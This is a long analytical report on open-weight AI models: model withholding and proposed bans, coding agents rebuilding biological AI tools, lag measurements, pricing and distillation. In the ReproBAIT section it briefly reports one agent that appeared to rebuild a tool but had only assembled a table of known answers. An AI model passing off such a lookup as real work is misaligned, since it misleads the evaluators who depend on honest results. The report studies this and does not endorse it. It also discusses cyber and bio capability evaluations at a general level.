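Some of the best-known open-weight developers have also withheld models. Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama series, but Alderson notes that it did not release the weights of its newer Muse Spark models. Safety was at least part of the reason. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that Meta's new model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and predicts that if Meta continues to withhold weights, many national AI projects will have to find another model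 to build on.

Some Chinese companies withheld models because the teams behind them needed revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai said that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. Alibaba launched three closed models within three days, including an image generator. In *The open-source runway*, Jordamøn (2026) noted that newer models in Alibaba's image and video families were appearing on a commercial platform but not on Hugging Face, where developers usually download open models.

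Other companies still publish their weights but attach more conditions. Under the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a company with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently in its product. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licence more permissive.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined what such closures could mean for national autonomy in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Companies have continued to release open-weight models so far, though the concern is reasonable. By late September, Alibaba had Qwen3.8 and Z.ai had GLM 5.3, both new models that Hedlin (2026) lists among the leading open-weight models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Meta had introduced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal device. Mozilla reported the same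 month that a major US laboratory had recently returned to open weights. The companies seem to decide model by model, keeping some that they can sell and releasing others to win users.

These closures also complicate the claim that access to closed models decides how open alternatives fare. When Alibaba withholds a model's weights, the public has one fewer open model, however much access Alibaba's engineers have to American models. Alibaba had a model ready and preferred to charge for it, so a more generous access policy at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have changed its decision.

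### The American debate over a ban

A government could also restrict open models. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and, according to Mozilla, decided against it. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so an American ban could stop US companies from publishing models, and perhaps from hosting foreign ones, but could not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from releasing new weights to the rest of the world. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. According to a commentary in Just Security, controls may gain time but probably cannot determine who leads when developers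 worldwide adapt and share models.

A ban would have been a far more severe test of the effects of restriction than anything that happened in June. The US government decided against one, so people are debating those effects without any results from a ban.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

Withholding a model prevents little if outsiders can rebuild it from what its developer has published. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for biological AI tools, which are specialised models that scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers keep the code of such tools private to protect their business or prevent misuse, and use managed access, deciding case by case who may use them.

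In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents either the whole scientific paper describing a tool or only its abstract, along with suitable training data, one graphics processor and twelve hours without internet access. They then compared each agent's version with the original tool on one measure of performance. One of the three tools they used was closed-source, and the other two were public.

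The agents matched the closed-source tool's published score, and the best of them exceeded the score of one public tool. None clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. One agent seemed to, but it had only assembled a table of known answers. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Giving the agents the full paper instead of the abstract made surprisingly little difference. Their average score on the public tool they could rebuild rose from 84.5% to 92.2% of the original's, and their score on the closed-source tool did not really change.

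Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself let a developer control who can obtain a tool's abilities. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) adds that rebuilding a tool from its paper could therefore undermine managed access as a protection against misuse. Restricting the coding agents would not solve the problem either, because two of the four were open-weight models, and the best attempt by one of these, Kimi K3, came within 3% of the public tool's score.

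The finding covers only three tools, and the agents may have remembered parts of the published work from their training. An automated check found clear signs of this in 7 of 72 attempts and weaker signs in 17 more. An agent could also score highly on one measure without fully reproducing a tool. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the training data, so keeping such data private may still be an effective barrier to copying. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore call for more work on controlling access to sensitive data.

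No one could rebuild Mythos the way the agents reproduced the two tools, because a frontier language model takes far more computing power to train. For the largest models, other groups' lack of compute protects the developer even when the method is public.

### Looking for an effect on open models

Most of the restrictions in 2026 were shorter than both open models' average lag of about four months and AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity.

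| What was withheld | Period in 2026 | Length | Compared with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Mythos-class model, from the public | Early April to June 9 | About nine weeks | About half |
| Fable 5, from everyone | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | About a sixth |
| Mythos 5, from the first US organisations to regain it | June 12 to June 26 | 14 days | About a ninth |
| GPT-5.6, from the public | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days | About a ninth |
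| Mythos models with fewer safeguards, from anyone without vetting | Since early April | Eight months so far | About double |

The suspension of Fable 5 would have set back an open developer's next model by roughly 19 days if the developer had relied on Fable 5 for all its training data and could find no substitute. The real delay would have been smaller because other strong models remained available. Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier differ by months depending on the test, so even a 19-day delay could not be detected.

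A good natural experiment needs an outside event that changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone. The June order was an outside event, because a jailbreak report prompted it and its timing had nothing to do with how open developers were progressing. But Anthropic suspended the models for everybody, so there was no similar group for comparison. For a few days after June 26, some US organisations had Mythos 5 while others did not, but those with access had regained it only with the government's approval. Neither they nor the partners who received GPT-5.6 early were typical.

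The order's effect is hard to isolate because so much else happened at the same time. Between June 9 and July 9, Anthropic launched, withdrew and restored Fable 5, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and then prepared to release it to everyone. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 later in July. K3's strength is weak evidence that the restrictions did no harm, because a large training run takes months and Moonshot had probably done much of the work before June 12. Any effect of the order would be more likely to appear in models released in the autumn, but by then developers had had Fable 5 back for months.

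Withholding a model can also distort measurements of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Anthropic announced a Mythos-class model in early April, but no model of that class was publicly released until June 9. Measuring the lag from the release date would make open developers look about nine weeks closer to the frontier than they were.

Customers can react faster than developers, since switching to another model may take only an afternoon. In early August DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested provider on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But Fable 5 had been available again for a month by then, and the order had never applied to Google's models.

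The regional bans have lasted long enough to have an effect, and they separate Chinese developers from Western developers of open models, who could use American services as ordinary customers. Yet Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and AISI found that the best open models' lag behind closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months. This is evidence that a formal ban is not enough to hold open models back. It does not show that access is useless, because Chinese companies may have used the closed models covertly, they differ from Western developers in funding, talent and willingness to publish, and they might have done better still with lawful access.

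## How far open-weight models lag, and what they cost

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Other estimates from the same year range from two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests and in the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### How to compute a lag

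*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, which Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on December 1, and 177 days behind on December 3.

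Fable 5.2 raised the top closed score to 368, which is 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Kimi's lag in days did not jump, because it still depended on when Fable 5.1 came out.

The average lag over time is therefore usually larger than the lag on release day. If open developers publish a new leading model every four months, and each is two months behind on release, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release and averages four. Raschka's figures for earlier flagship models are release-day lags (71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3), so they are not directly comparable with a yearly average.

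### Three months, then four

The longest-running averages come from Epoch AI, which uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounded to three months, or 7 index points. The gap varied a lot. It closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and opened again in September with OpenAI's o1-mini.

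Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of benchmark scores. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated the index from many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them.

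That rule is generous, because an open model can pass it while probably still being the weaker of the two. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, a bigger difference than the change from three months to four between its two studies. Epoch also switched from averaging over score levels in the first study to averaging over days in the second. The increase between the studies is therefore weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

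### Why points do not convert neatly into months

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch measured four. Much of the difference comes from using the generous rule to measure the lag, since the stricter one gives six months.

The frontier also advances unevenly. From August 7 to October 7, 2025, the top score among closed models rose by 0.3 points, from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. By December 11 it had reached 155.1, a rise that would take about four months at the trend rate.

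A hypothetical open model that scored exactly 150 on that December day would have been 5 points below the leader. Under Raschka's rule it would be 126 days behind, because GPT-5 had first reached 150 in August. Epoch's 2026 rule counts from the last day on which the closed leader was not clearly ahead. That could be as late as November 17, the day before Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to 153.1, in which case the lag would be only 24 days. Both lags are correct under their own definitions and describe the same 5-point gap.

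The scores also change because Epoch re-estimates the index as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data used for the May study and 161.7 in the September data. Different indexes also give different lags for the same model. On Epoch's September scores, the first closed model to match or beat Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Raschka's index puts K3 95 days behind, even though Raschka uses the later date when the weights became available. A difference of a few weeks between two published lags may therefore mean very little.

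### Longer lags in particular skills

The gap in one field can be larger than a broad index shows. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

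In July the UK government estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity, based on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In long simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model on cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker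 than the strongest closed American models.

A single benchmark can give almost the opposite impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a second test, which requires models to develop working exploits. The CyberGym result may reflect safeguards as well as skill, since Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass many cybersecurity requests to an older model. Barry's index is a better guide to the overall lag because it combines results from several tests.

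### Public tests and private ones

Developers may train on a public benchmark's questions by accident, because copies circulate online, or they may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for because its makers keep the questions secret.

Open models appear to lag considerably further on private benchmarks than on public ones. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in May 2026 found them about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison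 used about 110 such measurements.

Each measurement is dated to the open model's release, so the method shows how long recently closed gaps lasted, but not how long today's remaining gaps will last.

Several biases could make the private gap look too large. Private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. When a benchmark had skipped an important model, Claude Opus 4.7 usually judged whether the measurement still counted, and the researchers overruled some of its judgements.

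The private and public tests were also different tests, and all three classed as reasoning tests were private. Open models may simply be weaker at that sort of reasoning. Comparing public and hidden halves of the same benchmark would better isolate the effect of secrecy.

Still, training to the test is probably part of the explanation. Epoch's researchers also think open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. They give this as one reason their four-month estimate may be too low. If they are right, a company choosing a model for its own work should expect a gap closer to the longer estimates, because that work resembles a private benchmark more than a public one.

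### Whether the gap is closing

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the gap opens and closes in cycles, in which a closed laboratory makes an advance and the others then work out what it did and catch up. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and gives each era its own four benchmarks, because older tests become too easy to separate the leading models.

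The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era.

This is a bold conclusion to draw from three eras, and the result for the third depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which is well over half of 8.5 months. They also measure how long open models take to match the first strong model of an era. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models. The catch-up time can therefore shrink while open models remain just as far behind the current frontier.

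A trend can easily mislead, as a forecast by Dborin (2026) in *Prediction* shows. In June, Dborin extended the line of best fit for one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe this result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same firm, across which the average lag had stayed almost level, at just under five months, for the whole period. Using a different index from the firm, Raschka calculated that the best open model was 93 days behind on December 3.

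| Measurement | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, broad index, to October 2025 and then early 2026 | 3 months, then 4 | Slightly wider |
| 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private | Wider since January 2025 |
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks, June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Level |
| AISI, cybersecurity, 2025 and then July 2026 | 6–10 months, then 4–7 | Narrower |
| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match an era's first model | 8.5 months, then 4.8–6 | Narrower |
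| Raschka, four flagship releases, July 2024 to November 2026 | 71, 130, 95 and 64 days | No clear direction |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. The 17-benchmark comparison and both Epoch averages ended before Kimi K3 was released in July, while Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August, after what they call a breakout period for open models. By September 1, K3 was about 5 points behind the leading closed model on Epoch's index, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year. But a strong release shortens the lag for a while, and by December the best open model was again three months behind. The evidence fits a fluctuating lag better than a steady trend in either direction.

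### What open models cost

Customers also care about price, and open models are clearly cheaper. Mozilla, which favours open models, found in its September comparison that the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 30% of the list price. It scored three points below the closed model that led the index, at 60% of the price. Two economics papers cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that open models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability.

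List prices can mislead because one model may use many more tokens than another to do the same job. The UK's AISI avoids this problem by comparing the cost of finished tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open models through other hosts.

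*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* makes a similar comparison for programming and reports that GLM-5.2 was nearly as capable as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production, meaning real use in a product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Many of these developers would therefore still face their main obstacle if the capability gap narrowed.

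### Who uses them

Open models are popular. In the same survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On the marketplace OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

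These figures probably overstate the popularity of open models. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models and switch between them, and its data exclude everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also give the same weight to a cheap bulk job and an expensive piece of engineering. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since May 2025, even though much cheaper open models were available throughout.

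They also still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their set of benchmarks, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around Fable. Mozilla's figures suggest that the preference depends on the task. K3 debuted at the top of a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. In professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 leads it by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap is wider for very long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

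### Whether a lagging model can hold prices down

Once an open model is good enough for a job, a closed developer cannot charge much more for that job than the cost of hosting the open model, plus whatever the customer would pay to avoid switching. For some jobs, such as sorting customer emails, last year's models may have been good enough. The closed developer can charge a premium mainly for abilities that open models lack, and a four-month lag gives it roughly four months before a cheap alternative to each new ability appears.

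If restrictions on access lengthened the lag from four months to six, customers would wait two months longer for an open alternative to the newest closed models, but they would keep the open models they already had. The harm would fall mostly on people who need the newest abilities and cannot afford the premium for closed models, and two months might matter a lot to them.

It is hard to show that open models have pushed down the prices of closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed developers would also have lowered prices. Anthropic has cut the starting price of its Mythos models by about two-thirds since April, but competition from OpenAI's models could explain that as easily as competition from Chinese ones.

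Open models can also become more expensive. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first list-price increase by an open-model developer in Mozilla's record. Other companies may host DeepSeek's weights and charge less, but only if they have spare chips.

Financial markets give indirect evidence of what investors expect from open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examined 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, and tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Neither a model's distance behind the frontier nor an open model's country of origin explained the difference.

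Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to have different economic effects, even when their abilities are similar. One possible reason is that open models let many more firms invest in AI, which would raise the demand for credit. The study provides little evidence about price competition. If investors expected open releases to reduce the leading companies' profits, those companies' shares should fall. The study found some sign of this in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on. The bond results also rest on a small number of releases, and the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones.

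Usage data provide more direct evidence. Earlier research on one marketplace found that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and abilities, so some customers treat them as substitutes. Given this and the large price differences, open models probably hold down prices for work they can already do well. There is much less reason to think they hold down the price of the newest closed models.

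### What a lag cannot show

All these series leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. Models can stay private for months after training. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after the end of training, if Anthropic finished the underlying Mythos model in mid-February.

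Open developers also hold models back, though perhaps for less time. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The lag between finishing dates is therefore the lag between release dates plus however much longer the closed developer waited to release. Suppose a closed developer releases a model four months after finishing it, and an open developer releases an equal one a month after finishing it. If the open release comes four months after the closed one, the open developer finished seven months later.

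The length of a lag also doesn't show what caused it. An open developer could be four months behind because it has fewer chips, waits for others to publish their methods, or trains on a closed model's outputs once they become available. Release timing can rule out only a few explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 64 days after Fable 5.1, which was probably too little time to pretrain a large model from scratch but enough to fine-tune an existing one on Fable's answers.

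The gap between the two best open models is just as ambiguous. On December 3, Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. This could be because American developers are held back by obeying rules against distillation that Chinese developers ignore, as Sequoia Capital argues, or because Amazon started later or aimed for a model that was cheap to run. To tell how much a stronger teacher contributes, researchers have to vary the teacher while keeping the student and the rest of its training the same.

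## Experiments on what a model gains from a stronger teacher

A university team can afford to train the same small model several times, on a frontier model's reasoning, on answers alone or with no teacher, and count how many problems each version solves. Such experiments have found that reasoning traces help a great deal on some tests and only slightly on others. There is much less evidence that the traces have to come from a frontier model.

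### How distillation works

A developer who distils a model through its public service goes through four steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** These determine what the student will learn. Good prompts are costly to produce in large numbers, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*
2. **Collect the teacher's outputs.** The developer sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the response, with the reasoning trace if the service shows it.
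3. **Filter them.** In mathematics the developer can discard responses whose final answer is wrong, and in programming those that fail a test.
4. **Train the student.** The student learns to predict each saved response, one token at a time.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that a model wrote. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

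$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $r_i$ is the teacher's response to it, and $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to the response's $t$-th token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token in the teacher's response adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gives it 0.01. The student therefore gets a training signal at 500 tokens from a 500-token solution, but at only one or two from a bare answer such as "24".

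Anyone who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Closed services rarely reveal these probabilities, and according to Libon and colleagues, many providers restricted access to them because the probabilities make a model easier to copy. Each response from an open-weight teacher can therefore give the student more information than a response from an equally capable closed one.

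Reinforcement learning gives the student no text to imitate. In the method that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program scores each attempt for a correct answer and the right format. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which compares its reward $R_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

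Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that question. A teacher's solution is most useful on such questions, because the student doesn't have to find it first. However, imitation doesn't reward the student for finding a better method than the teacher's.

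### Reasoning traces compared with bare answers

The clearest measurement of what traces add comes from Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, on several kinds of data. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The last row of the table comes from their main experiment, in which the teacher was a small open-weight model.

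| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | About 57% | 15.17% |

On GSM8K, training on the commercial models' traces raised the student's score by 48 to 51 percentage points more than training on answers alone. On MATH, the traces added only 1 to 5 points, and most of the improvement came from the questions and answers, which need no teacher.

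The starting score of 0.76% understates what the student knew. The student was a base model, so some of the rise probably reflects learning to answer in the form the test expects. The student trained on questions and answers is the better baseline because it had the same chance to learn that form.

The small gain on MATH could mean that a model of this size can't follow harder arguments, but a limit on response length may also have contributed. In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues cut off the teacher's responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 62% of the MATH problems under that limit, while Epoch AI lists the same model at 92.8% on a MATH benchmark. If the limit also applied to the commercial models, many of their traces would have ended before reaching a solution.

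### Why traces teach more than answers

In one GSM8K question, an aeroplane has 12 rows of 8 seats, passengers may use only three quarters of the seats, and the task is to find how many stay empty. A student model trained only on answers has to produce "24" immediately. One trained on reasoning traces can write that there are 96 seats, then that passengers may use 72, then that 24 remain. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can use the same steps on a question with different numbers.

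Students also seem to pick up general habits of reasoning from few examples. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), Hu, Lu and colleagues distilled a model using fewer than 920 examples, and it outperformed both the base model and models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model used logical connectives much more often, along with phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud. It also more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), they found that reinforcement learning alone did not make these habits significantly more common.

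Word counts cannot prove that the habits caused the better scores. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a more direct test by Lippmann and Yang, who wrote synthetic responses in one consistent, systematic style. A student model learned more from these than from a stronger model's complex reasoning. If much of the benefit comes from style and habits, the student must already have most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining, and many teachers could bring it out. A frontier teacher would then matter mainly for problems that weaker teachers cannot solve.

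### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek published an early and influential set of distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of several sizes on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares the Qwen models' results on AIME (a mathematics competition for strong school pupils), MATH, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
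|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is far smaller than its teacher.

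How much of the teacher's ability a student retains depends heavily on the test. The smallest student, which can run on a laptop, keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability the student retains.

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute saved vary just as much. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH. For broader ability, the essay cites Olmo 3, the fully open model from Ai2, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 didn't rely on distillation alone, so distillation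 contributed at most a factor of six. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the distilled GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

These savings required little data. By the essay's estimate, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many. The comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, however, because the Qwen students had already undergone expensive pretraining.

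### Reasoning learned without a teacher's traces

DeepSeek also showed that a large model can learn to reason without imitating anyone's reasoning. It trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning. The model made about 5.3 million attempts at problems over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, the score was 86.7%. The model gradually learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format.

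R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by adding a few thousand example solutions in a conversational style, more supervised fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero was not completely free of other models' influence either. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add them deliberately but that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can do without a teacher's traces after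 pretraining, but not how well the method would work on a base model that had never seen another model's text.

Small models seem to need a teacher more than large ones do. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek found that its distilled small models performed better than small models it trained with the same reinforcement learning. This is plausibly because a weak model rarely solves a hard problem by itself, so it seldom earns a reward to learn from. But the developers of the leading open-weight models have large base models, and R1-Zero suggests that such a model can discover much of this reasoning by itself if its developer can afford the attempts.

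### The best teacher is not always the strongest model

In the first table, the student learned GSM8K slightly better from a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model than from any of the three commercial models. The small teacher, itself distilled from R1, also beat two of the three on MATH. A developer who wanted this student to solve these problems would have gained almost nothing from access to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

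Differences of two or three points are weak evidence for ranking the teachers, which Allouah and colleagues were not trying to do. The commercial models' traces may have been shorter or in a less useful format. GSM8K is also easy enough for all four teachers that a stronger one can add little.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on how to make training data for reasoning models. They found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests the student models were being trained for. A model that solves problems well can still write solutions that are hard for a smaller model to imitate.

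Ai2 met another limit when it built Olmo 3 in 2025. After the model had learned from a large set of good traces, more fine-tuning on responses from the stronger Qwen3 32B made it worse. The same responses improved the model when Ai2 paired each one with a poor response from a tiny model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two. At that stage, the model gained from the contrast between good and bad responses, and Ai2 produced both with open-weight models.

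These findings weaken the argument that open developers depend on frontier models for training data, at least for mathematics and at the model sizes these researchers studied. The argument remains plausible for tasks that no open-weight model can do at all, because developers then have no weaker teacher to use instead.

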